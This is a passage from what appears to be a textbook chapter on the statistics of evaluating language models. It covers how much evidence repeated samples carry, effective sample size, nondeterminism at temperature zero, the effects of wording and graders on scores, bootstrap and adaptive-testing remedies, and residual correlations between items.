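The evidence against a general guess parameter is fairly good for refusals, because they have no chance level and adding the parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, we can infer little from the small improvements about how often models guess, because few of the models tested were weak enough to need to guess. Only a few of the safety benchmarks gave the slip parameter a fair test.

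An evaluator can include guessing without estimating it by fixing the lower limit at one divided by the number of options, as Kearns does. This adds no parameters, so AIC and BIC don't penalise it. It is an approximation, because weak models don't choose at random. Li and colleagues warn that a lower limit can also reflect memorised answers, a preference for certain options or the format of the prompt. One question in Zhou and colleagues' data, about why people forget, has four options and an estimated guess probability of 0.75. Its text is publicly available online, so memorisation may explain the high figure.

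## The same prompt sampled many times

The easiest way to collect more answers from a language model is to ask it the same question again. Suppose a model attempts 1/2 + 1/3 in ten separate sessions and gets it right every time. With the earlier slip probability of 0.1 and guess probability of 0.25, one right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 3.6. Ten independent right answers would multiply them by 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000, and raise the probability of mastery from 0.5 to 0.999997. But if the model's result on an item never varies, the first result determines the other nine, so they add no evidence. The odds then rise only by a factor of 3.6, and the probability of mastery rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

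When a model answers the same prompt correctly ten times, the nine extra answers show only that it solves this problem reliably. Whatever made the first answer right, whether skill, memory or a shortcut, also made the others right.

### What ten samples are worth

Most models fall between these extremes. They solve some items nearly every time, some never and some now and then. Write *r* for a model's success rate on one item over many sessions, and *m* for the average of *r* across items. The correlation between two samples of the same item, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is

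ρ = Var(*r*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

It is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every item, and 1 if it always solves some items and never solves the rest.

The effective sample size is the number of independent responses that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For *n* samples of one item, it is

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The formula follows from the variance of the number of right answers. Each of the *n* samples contributes *m*(1 − *m*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*m*(1 − *m*), so the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent samples. Ten samples with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent samples. More samples hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, here 1.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take this correction from survey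 statistics, where several people from one household provide less information than the same number of strangers.

The next table shows the correction applied to ten right answers, assuming that success rates on the skill's items average 0.90 for models that have the skill and 0.25 for models that lack it. Within each group, the rates vary from item to item according to a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

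| Correlation | Effective sample size | Factor from ten right answers | Probability of mastery, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 366,000 | 0.999997 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 164 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.78 |

The effective sample size gives the exact variance of an average but only a rough estimate of the odds. At a correlation of 0.8, raising 3.6 to the power 1.2 gives a little under 5, while the full calculation gives 5.5. A thousand right answers in a row would raise the factor only to about 12, less than the 13 from one right answer to each of two independent items.

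*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a model of the same form to a different problem, in which a language model classifies the same text repeatedly and the text's true label is unknown. The statistical model has two error rates and a correlation between the repeated judgements. Ignoring that correlation can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, Gallo, Goh and colleagues re-examined a paper from the medical journal JAMA and found that treating repeated prompts as independent had led to misleading claims of statistical significance.

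For estimating the success rate on the item, though, repeated samples are almost independent evidence. Bay and Yearick checked this with a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After they allowed for each problem's own success rate, the correlation within a session was only 0.0007. A thousand samples therefore give a very precise estimate of the success rate on 1/2 + 1/3. Local independence in a slip-and-guess model is a stronger assumption, because it holds only the mastery state fixed, and the item's success rate can still vary.

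### Between items and within items

A score varies for two reasons. Another test would contain easier or harder items, and another run of the same test would produce different answers. With *N* items and *n* samples of each, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of the average score as

Var(score) = *V*(between) / *N* + *V*(within) / (*N* × *n*)

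*V*(between) is the variance of success rates across items, and *V*(within) is the average variance between samples of the same item. Taking more samples per item reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both. If an evaluator wants only the success rate on these items, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the first term doesn't matter and resampling can remove nearly all the uncertainty. The first term still matters for any claim about similar items.

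Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 86 medium-difficulty questions from GAIA, a test of AI agents. Their figures imply a between-item variance of 0.187 and a within-item variance of 0.064. The average score from one run would have a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Averaging all 64 runs, more than 5,500 attempts, reduces it to 4.7. Adding 86 new questions and asking all 172 once would reduce it to 3.8.

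Bay and Yearick's rule of thumb for estimating average accuracy is to take about 1/ρ samples per problem, which was about two in their data, and use the remaining samples on more problems. If no new problems are available, rewording the old ones at least changes some of what the samples have in common.

Resampling is more useful for comparing two models on the same items, because items that are hard for both largely cancel out of the difference. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the remaining noise typically comes more from sampling answers than from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points with one sample per problem and no pairing of the two models' results by problem. Pairing lowers it to 8, and also averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and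 4.

As with NIST's puzzles, only repeated samples can separate a lapse from a lasting failure. *Reliability*, another chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, treats a lasting peculiarity of one model on one item, such as a memorised question, as an interaction between respondent and item. DINA gives every item its own slip and guess values, but it can't capture this interaction because those values are the same for every respondent.

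### How strongly samples agree

Several groups have measured the correlation on real tests. The last column gives its reciprocal, which is the most independent responses that any number of samples of one item can be worth. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 16 models on 99 coding problems with five runs each, and its figures are medians under two prompts.

| Source | Test | Correlation | Largest effective sample size |
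|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) | 0.41 to 0.61 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* | Coding | 0.74 and 0.77 | about 1.3 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES (finding and combining facts) | 0.50 to 0.74 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA (tasks for agents) | 0.30 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

The mathematics figures come from logs with 10,000 samples per problem. Those 10,000 samples provide about as much information about a model's average accuracy as two independent samples would.

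A correlation can be low even when a model's answers vary little. GPT-4o with web search had the lowest value, 0.30, on the hardest GAIA questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs there are essentially unreliable. But the agent got only 6.6% of its attempts right, and its within-item variance was 0.04, about half its value on the easiest questions, where the correlation was 0.56. The correlation fell because the agent failed nearly every hard question, so its success rate hardly differed between questions.

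The estimated correlation also depends on the method of estimation. On the easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's estimate was 0.65 with two trials per question and 0.56 with 64. Most of this decline comes from bias in the method. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-item variance from the average score on each question, and an average of two trials still contains a lot of run-to-run noise, which inflates the estimate. Bay and Yearick recommend an estimator that subtracts this noise.

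All of these tests also cover more than one skill, which raises the correlation, since a model that can do algebra but not geometry will fail the geometry problems every time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents, where pooling several tasks makes differences between tasks look like differences between agent configurations. To estimate mastery, an evaluator needs the correlation among items on a single skill, with the mastery state held fixed, and this may well be lower than the figures in the table.

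### Two groups of items or a continuum?

Even the simplest slip-and-guess model can produce a high correlation between samples of the same item. Suppose a benchmark covers many skills, a language model has half of them, and slips and guesses occur independently at each attempt. The language model's success rate is then 0.90 on half of the items and 0.25 on the other half. This gives a correlation of 0.43, well within the range for mathematics, although the samples are independent once the mastery state is fixed. Ten right answers to one item would therefore multiply the odds that the language model has the skill by 366,000.

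The distribution of success rates can distinguish this case from one where slips and guesses are lasting features of particular items. With one slip value and one guess value, items should fall into two groups, each with a single success rate.

Repeated guesses at the same item are far from independent. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave a language model the answer options for about 12,000 legal questions without the questions themselves, eight times each, reordering the options each time. The model chose the right option 38% of the time. If each choice were a fresh guess at that rate, about 2% of the items would have no right answers in eight attempts, and about six items would have eight. Instead, 29% had none and 1,419 items had eight. Some questions' options evidently give the answer away and others' mislead, so a second success on the same item is weak evidence against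 guessing.

The coding results support the same conclusion. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted a Beta distribution to each model's success rates. Both parameters were far below 1, which makes the distribution U-shaped, with most problems near 0% or 100%. Two groups of problems could also produce a correlation of 0.74 if slip and guess were both about 7% and the model had half the skills. It is hard to distinguish a success rate of 93% from one of 99% with only five runs.

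In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) had 80 trials per problem for 104 combinations of model and benchmark. They fitted mixtures of one to four Beta curves and used BIC to choose the number, which was one in 95% of the fits. This is weaker evidence for a continuum than it seems, because a single U-shaped curve already has two peaks, and 100 of the 104 combinations involved only 30 to 53 problems, too few for BIC to justify many extra parameters.

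The other four combinations each had 3,600 graduate-level science questions. With five trials per question, BIC still selected one curve every time. Two equal groups with success rates of 0.25 and 0.90 would have been easy to detect in these data. More questions would have had exactly one right answer (20%) than none (12%), with another peak at five out of five. No single Beta curve can produce both peaks. With 35 or more trials, 75% of the fits needed at least two curves. But each curve covers a range of success rates, so a second curve may only correct the shape of the first.

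The results fit a continuous range of success rates, with many items near 0% or 100%, better than two fixed rates. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, a Beta distribution with the average and correlation that Bay and Yearick report would put 29% of the problems below a 10% success rate, 26% above 90%, and 45% in between. Many failures of a capable model are therefore likely to recur when the evaluator repeats the item, and counting these repeated failures as separate slips overstates the evidence that the model lacks the skill.

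### Success as attempts increase

The spread of success rates also determines how quickly a model solves new items as it gets more attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of items solved at least once in *k* attempts. If every item had the same success rate *m*, pass@*k* would be 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that this formula can overstate pass@*k* when success rates differ between items.

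The error can be large. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts at MATH problems right, with a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same problem. The simple formula predicts that 4% of the problems remain unsolved after ten attempts, while a Beta distribution with the same average and correlation predicts 41%, because the model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts and then keeps failing the hard ones.

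For a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k* to the power −α, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also derives. Here α is about 0.29, so making ten times as many attempts only roughly halves the unsolved share. The curve predicts that the model solves 94% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, but the measured figure was 98%, so the Beta distribution is only approximately right for the hardest problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found a standard Beta distribution too inflexible, and uses a version with a third parameter.

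Solving an item once in many attempts is poor evidence of a skill. If a model without the skill guesses independently with a 0.25 chance of being right each time, it gets at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time. Being right on every attempt is more informative, but an evaluator with five samples per item can't observe how often a model would succeed sixty times in a row. Treating the fraction of those five samples that succeeded as the item's exact success rate overestimates how often the model would do so, because it assumes that a model with five successes on an item will always succeed on it.

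Tironi and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict results over 60 attempts from five attempts. They averaged the errors for two measures, the share of problems solved every time and a summary of pass@*k* for *k* up to 60. On the science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they used the observed rates directly. On the smaller mathematics sets, it was 5 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 15. If an evaluator already has as many samples as the measure requires, direct counting is more accurate.

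Taking the most common answer from many samples doesn't remove persistent errors. In the log with 256 attempts per session, the small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. For the 43% where it produced a right answer but a wrong one was most common, further sampling makes the wrong answer win the vote more reliably.

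### Temperature zero

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to avoid random variation. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest computed probability. In theory, every run is then identical, so the correlation between runs is 1 and a second run adds no information.

In practice the runs can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a result. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text depends on that choice. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have"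 43.91% in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab attributes the differences mainly to changes in server load, which alter the batch size. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

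Changing the batch doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one prompt run alone with the same prompt in four different batches, and only one of the four batched outputs differed from the solo output, starting at token 58. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that full determinism also causes an average slowdown of about 34%.

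Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size to measure the effect on scores. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave diverging texts on over 90% of the problems in MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, 2.2% of the texts diverged. The model's accuracy with BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point, so most of the differences in wording didn't change the score.

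On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points with BF16. Deciding each problem by a fair coin toss would produce about the same spread, which is the most to expect if results vary independently across problems. With only 12 runs, the estimate may exaggerate the spread, but some configurations may also have changed the results on several problems in the same direction. If so, averaging over more problems would reduce the noise less than an evaluator would expect.

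*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes exact replay, which reproduces the same output, from distributional reproducibility, which concerns the range of outputs a model produces. Exact replay helps an evaluator check someone else's result, but it doesn't measure how reliably the model solves an item. At temperature zero, a model can correctly answer both a problem it solves in 55% of random samples and one it solves in 99%.

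A model's zero-temperature answer still carries some information about its sampled answers. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, 2026) used it as a prior when they had only one sampled answer per problem from each of 20 models. This reduced the variance of their estimates by 16% to 52%, but could bias the ranking when a model's zero-temperature and sampled answers disagreed.

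## The same question in different words

Twenty sampled answers to "Add 1/2 and 1/3" show how well a language model handles that exact wording. If the model does worse with "Add" than with "What is the sum of", the average score underestimates its ability to add fractions, and more samples of the same wording will not correct this. Jo and Wilson argue that whole benchmarks have this problem, because nearly every question comes in a single wording.

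### A score with a wording effect

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a score as a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson add a term for wording. Write τᵢ for a model's true success rate on question *i*, and *w*(*x*) for the shift that wording *x* causes. Then

score = τᵢ + *w*(*x*) + random error

Repeated sampling averages out the random error but not the wording shift, which is the same in every sample. Jo and Wilson assume that the random errors are independent across questions. They also assume that the shifts average to zero over the ways people would naturally word a question, so τᵢ is the average success rate over those wordings.

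In their account, a benchmark's author first chooses a question and then decides how to phrase it. The questions chosen can be roughly independent, but the phrasings all share the author's style.

Even weak dependence between the wording shifts can greatly increase the error in a benchmark average. Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the benchmark has 500 questions. If the shifts are independent, they nearly cancel, and the typical error in the average is 0.7 points. If the shifts on any two questions have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error is 4.8 points, and adding more questions cannot bring it below 4.7.

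### Why the true success rate cannot be identified

Suppose unlimited sampling has established that a model solves one question 80% of the time in its printed wording.

1. The data determine only the sum, τᵢ + *w*(*x*) = 0.80.
2. Choose any constant *c*, add it to τᵢ and subtract it from *w*(*x*). The sum is still 0.80.
3. Both versions therefore give every possible set of answers the same probability, and no amount of further sampling can favour one over the other.

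The true rate could be 70% with a wording that adds 10 points, or 90% with a wording that subtracts 10. Assuming that the shifts average to zero does not determine which is right, because the shifts from untested wordings could offset this one in either case. The assumption helps once the evaluator draws many natural rewordings at random, since their average success rate approaches τᵢ.

Jo and Wilson attribute the problem to dependent phrasings, but for a single question, using only one phrasing is enough to cause it. Dependence matters for the benchmark's average. If each question's phrasing were drawn independently from its natural rewordings, the shifts would cancel across questions and the average would be accurate, even though no single τᵢ was known.

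### Seven small models and eight tasks

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four of the tasks came from LMEntry, a set of elementary language tasks such as finding a rhyme, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. Each task had about 150 alternative instruction formats. For each question, they drew 20 formats at random, shuffled any answer options, and compared the average score with the average for 20 answers to the original prompt.

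Across the 56 combinations of model and task, the two averages often differed, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of a Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so no single correction to the benchmark would fix all three. Some rankings also changed. For example, the smallest Gemma model scored higher than a larger one on the original questions about causation, but lower after they were reworded.

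Some of the shift may come from the order of the options, which also changed. At least one published example is also faulty. The original asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the rewording offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may only be a misprint, but if a rewording changed which answers are correct, the resulting shift in responses would look like an effect of wording.

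Jo and Wilson also report that scores on individual rewordings typically lie 10 to 50 points from the question's average. This is much weaker evidence, because sampling noise alone could produce the whole range. They appear to have taken one randomly sampled answer per rewording, and each answer scores either 0 or 1. A model with the same success rate *p* under every wording would then show an average distance of about 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 points at *p* = 0.5 and 10 points at *p* = 0.95.

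In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote five rewordings of each question, and both it and GPT-4.1 answered them. Results shifted by 0 to 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Measurements on newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks where models write their own answers. They removed sampling noise by always taking the most probable next token. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks rejected those that changed the meaning. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent. The averages include the original wording.

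| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Most common answer over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 |

Rewording the questions typically moved accuracy by 5 points or less, but for some models it switched up to 23% of the answers between right and wrong. Accuracy moved less because opposite changes cancel in the average. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

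In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made several kinds of changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
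|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, but typos and spacing changes lowered its accuracy nearly as much as they did for some of the open models. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy but only reduced the loss under such changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that score recorded behaviour against an instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

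### Scoring rules and graders

A new wording can also change the form of a right answer, so that the scoring program no longer recognises it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models under 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. When they scored a Gemma model on one set of science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared each written answer with the key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

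Jo and Wilson extracted answers with text-matching rules, which they considered adequate for questions with fixed options. Some of the shifts they reported may still come from answers the rules misread. But better scoring does not make individual questions stable. When people checked a sample of the answers from Hua and colleagues' study, only 52% of the questions from GPQA's hardest subset had the same verdict under all 12 templates.

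Using a language model as a grader also adds a source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into parts. Leaving out the interactions, it is

Var(average) = *V*(questions) / *N* + *V*(wordings) / *W* + *V*(graders) / *G*

for *N* questions, *W* wordings and *G* graders. With one wording and one grader, the last two terms stay the same however many questions the evaluator adds, so a confidence interval based only on the number of questions becomes more misleading as the test grows.

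Messing applied the full version to 141 responses from a safety benchmark, with three graders. Differences between graders accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for 17%. Another 12% came from differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each grader, while the overall effect of the wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and a second one, on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Using three graders with three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error at nine times the cost.

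Other work also finds that graders matter more than prompts. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between graders made up over 94% of the variance of the average score on a set of open-ended questions. Questions accounted for more of the variation in individual scores than graders did, but differences between questions average out over a long test and a grader's leniency doesn't. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of grader explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2%, but their interaction explained 5.6%, so a prompt that works well for one grader may not suit another. Grading everything twice with the same instructions won't reveal this because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, it measures only sampling noise.

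Multiple-choice tests with an answer key don't need a grader, and on these Messing found that wording had little effect. Accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt.

The two figures measure different things. Messing's prompts were careful rephrasings of the instructions, while Romanou and colleagues also introduced typos and stray characters. Their figure also describes single answers, including any sampling noise, whereas Messing's describes an average in which most changes cancel out. Messing's share would also grow with the length of the test. With 200 questions, the ordinary standard error at this accuracy is about 2.6 points, much larger than a difference of 1.4 points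 between prompts. With 10,000 questions, it is 0.4 points, and the choice of prompt matters more than the choice of questions.

### Resampling whole questions

Jo and Wilson's first remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Ask every question in several wordings and average the scores for each question.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each question brings all its rewordings with it.
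3. Average the scores of the drawn questions.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Suppose a test has ten fraction problems in 20 wordings each, and a model solves eight of the problems in every wording and the other two in none. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A bootstrap that resamples whole problems gives about 12.6 points, because the test contains only ten different problems.

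This corrects the uncertainty estimate but doesn't remove any bias in the rewordings. Jo and Wilson prove that as the number of rewordings of a question grows, their average score approaches τᵢ plus the average shift introduced by the procedure that wrote them. If every question uses the same 20 templates, resampling questions also can't measure how much the result depends on those templates.

When the budget is limited, they recommend using only a few rewordings per question, but at least three, and as many questions as possible. After a first round, the evaluator can use any remaining queries on the questions whose results varied most.

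### An adaptive test

The second remedy needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the earlier answers. It uses the two-parameter curve from item response theory, and the evaluator must already know each question's difficulty and discrimination.

1. Start by assuming that the model has average ability.
2. Choose the unused question that carries the most information at the current estimate. This favours questions with high discrimination that the model has about a 50% chance of solving.
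3. Ask it in all its rewordings and average the scores.
4. Raise the ability estimate if the model has done better than the curve predicts, and lower it if worse.
5. Stop when another question changes the standard error by less than 0.0001.

In the experiment, the test used fewer questions than the accuracy estimates and separated some models that accuracy could not. It can still take more queries than an ordinary test. With 20 rewordings per question, a test that stops after a tenth of the questions takes twice as many queries as asking every question once. Estimating the difficulties and discriminations beforehand takes many more queries.

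The standard error is also too small, because the method counts 20 rewordings of a question as 20 independent answers. The clustered bootstrap avoids this mistake. After one well-matched question with discrimination 1.5, the method reports a standard error of 0.30 on the ability scale. If results for different wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.9 and the standard error should be 0.97. The mistake also makes the test stop too early. If all the questions were like this one, it would stop after about 130, whereas the same rule with the correct standard error would require about 285.

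### Do wording effects average to zero?

If τᵢ is defined as the average success rate over natural rewordings, the shifts average to zero automatically. The assumption is then meaningful only once someone specifies which rewordings count as natural. An evaluator can test whether a benchmark's own wordings give the same average as another reasonable set.

On GSM8K, all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested did worse when rewordings were included, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or some rewordings may have been faulty. People who compared about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few percent of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. Taking the most common answer across versions of a question would hide such faults, and for GPT-4.1 that answer was almost as accurate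 as its answer to the original. However, Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checks.

Changes in difficulty can shift a model's average accuracy even when they are evenly balanced. Suppose a model solves a question 90% of the time, and half of the question's rewordings are 1.5 units easier on the logistic scale of item response theory and half are 1.5 units harder. The success rates are then 98% and 67%, which average 82%. A weak model would gain on average from the same changes. The TruthfulQA results fit this pattern, since all six models that scored above 50% lost accuracy and five of the seven below 50% gained. The SimpleQA results do not, because most of the models lost accuracy there despite scoring below 40%.

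Jo and Wilson accept that the true distribution of natural phrasings is unknowable and that any procedure for generating them is a modelling decision. Generated rewordings can resemble the natural ones more closely than the original wording does and still be more biased, though Jo and Wilson argue that a closer resemblance always reduces the bias. Suppose 45% of natural wordings raise the score by 10 points, 45% lower it by 10 points and 10% have no effect. A generated set with shares of 55%, 35% and 10% is a close match, but its average is 2 points too high. The original wording alone has no bias if it is one of the neutral ones.

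Most of these studies had a language model write the rewordings, and its style may not match that of real users. Romanou and colleagues suspect that such paraphrases make questions easier, either because they standardise the language or because models do better with text that a model wrote. Messing regards sensitivity estimates based on these paraphrases as a lower bound, since the paraphrases may resemble one another more than versions by different people would. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared paraphrases of answer options by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 and got the same pattern of results with all three, so the pattern isn't due to the quirks of one model, though it could still be due to a style that all three share.

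Automatic checks narrow the range further, because they reject the ambiguous and incomplete questions that people often ask. Messing's rule is similarly strict, treating prompts as equivalent only if the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method all stay the same. This is sensible for isolating the effect of wording, but the conditions are more controlled than in real use. An evaluator who wants to predict how well a homework tutor will perform should sample the messages that students send, including their spelling mistakes.

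### Noise, or part of the skill?

Sensitivity to wording can be measurement error or a gap in the skill, depending on which skill is being measured. Suppose a model fails fraction problems only when they mention jugs. If the skill is adding fractions, the failure is measurement error, but if the skill is solving fraction problems as people pose them, the model lacks part of it.

Faghih and colleagues report both extremes, along with the average. They define "maximum capability" as the share of questions that a model solves in at least one wording, and "reliable capability" as the share it solves in every wording. In slip-and-guess terms, maximum capability treats one success as proof of the skill, which is right only if the guess probability is zero. Reliable capability treats one failure as proof that the skill is missing, which is right only if the slip probability is zero. Both measures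 also depend on the number of rewordings, since each extra one can only raise maximum capability and lower reliable capability.

Failures caused by wording violate local independence when several questions share a wording. Suppose a model can add fractions but slips 5% of the time in most wordings and 55% of the time in one wording out of ten, for an average of 10%. The evaluator puts ten problems in one randomly chosen wording, and the model solves four.

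If the slips were independent and the guess probability were 25%, this result would be about 1,060 times as probable from a model without the skill as from a model with it. Starting from even odds, the probability of mastery would fall to 0.1%. But the test may have used the one bad wording, and allowing for that reduces the factor to about 6 and raises the probability of mastery to 14%. If the evaluator instead draws a separate wording at random for each of the ten problems, the slips are independent again, and the test needs no extra queries.

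## Dependence between different questions and between related models

Even when each problem has its own wording, the questions on a test may still share a passage of text, a topic, an answer format or a sub-skill that the fitted ability leaves out. An evaluator with answers from many models can look for such links by checking whether models that do unexpectedly badly on one question also do unexpectedly badly on another.

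### Correlating the residuals

The usual check is a statistic called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984:

1. Fit an ability curve and use it to predict each model's chance of success on each item.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score of 0 or 1. The difference is the residual.
3. For each pair of items, correlate the residuals across models. The result is the pair's residual correlation.

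Suppose five language models answer two equally hard fraction problems, A and B, so each model's predicted chance of success is the same on both problems.

| Model | Predicted chance | Score on A | Score on B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
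| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Each column of residuals sums to zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares: 0.36 / √(1.26 × 1.46) = 0.27. It is positive because of model 2, which was expected to solve both problems but failed both. With only five models, chance could easily produce a value this large.

Under local independence, residual correlations should be close to zero. A common rule flags a pair of questions if their residual correlation is more than 0.20 above the average for the test. According to *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, the rule comes from simulations by Christensen and colleagues, who also held that no single cut-off suits every test.

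### Small correlations add up on long tests

Li and colleagues checked Q3 on the five benchmarks for which they built adaptive tests, using about 3,500 to 4,700 models for each. The average residual correlation was 0.004 on HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a short text, and 0.002 on GSM8K. About 1% of HellaSwag question pairs exceeded the 0.20 threshold. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, with exceptions that probably come from shared templates or overlapping topics.

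Even an average correlation of 0.004 can substantially increase the variance of a total score, because that variance includes a covariance for every pair of items. Among models of equal ability, and for items with similar variances, an average correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, as with repeated samples of one prompt. For 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.004, this factor is about 5. The next table uses the actual number of items in each benchmark.

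| Benchmark | Items | Average residual correlation | Pairs above the threshold | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
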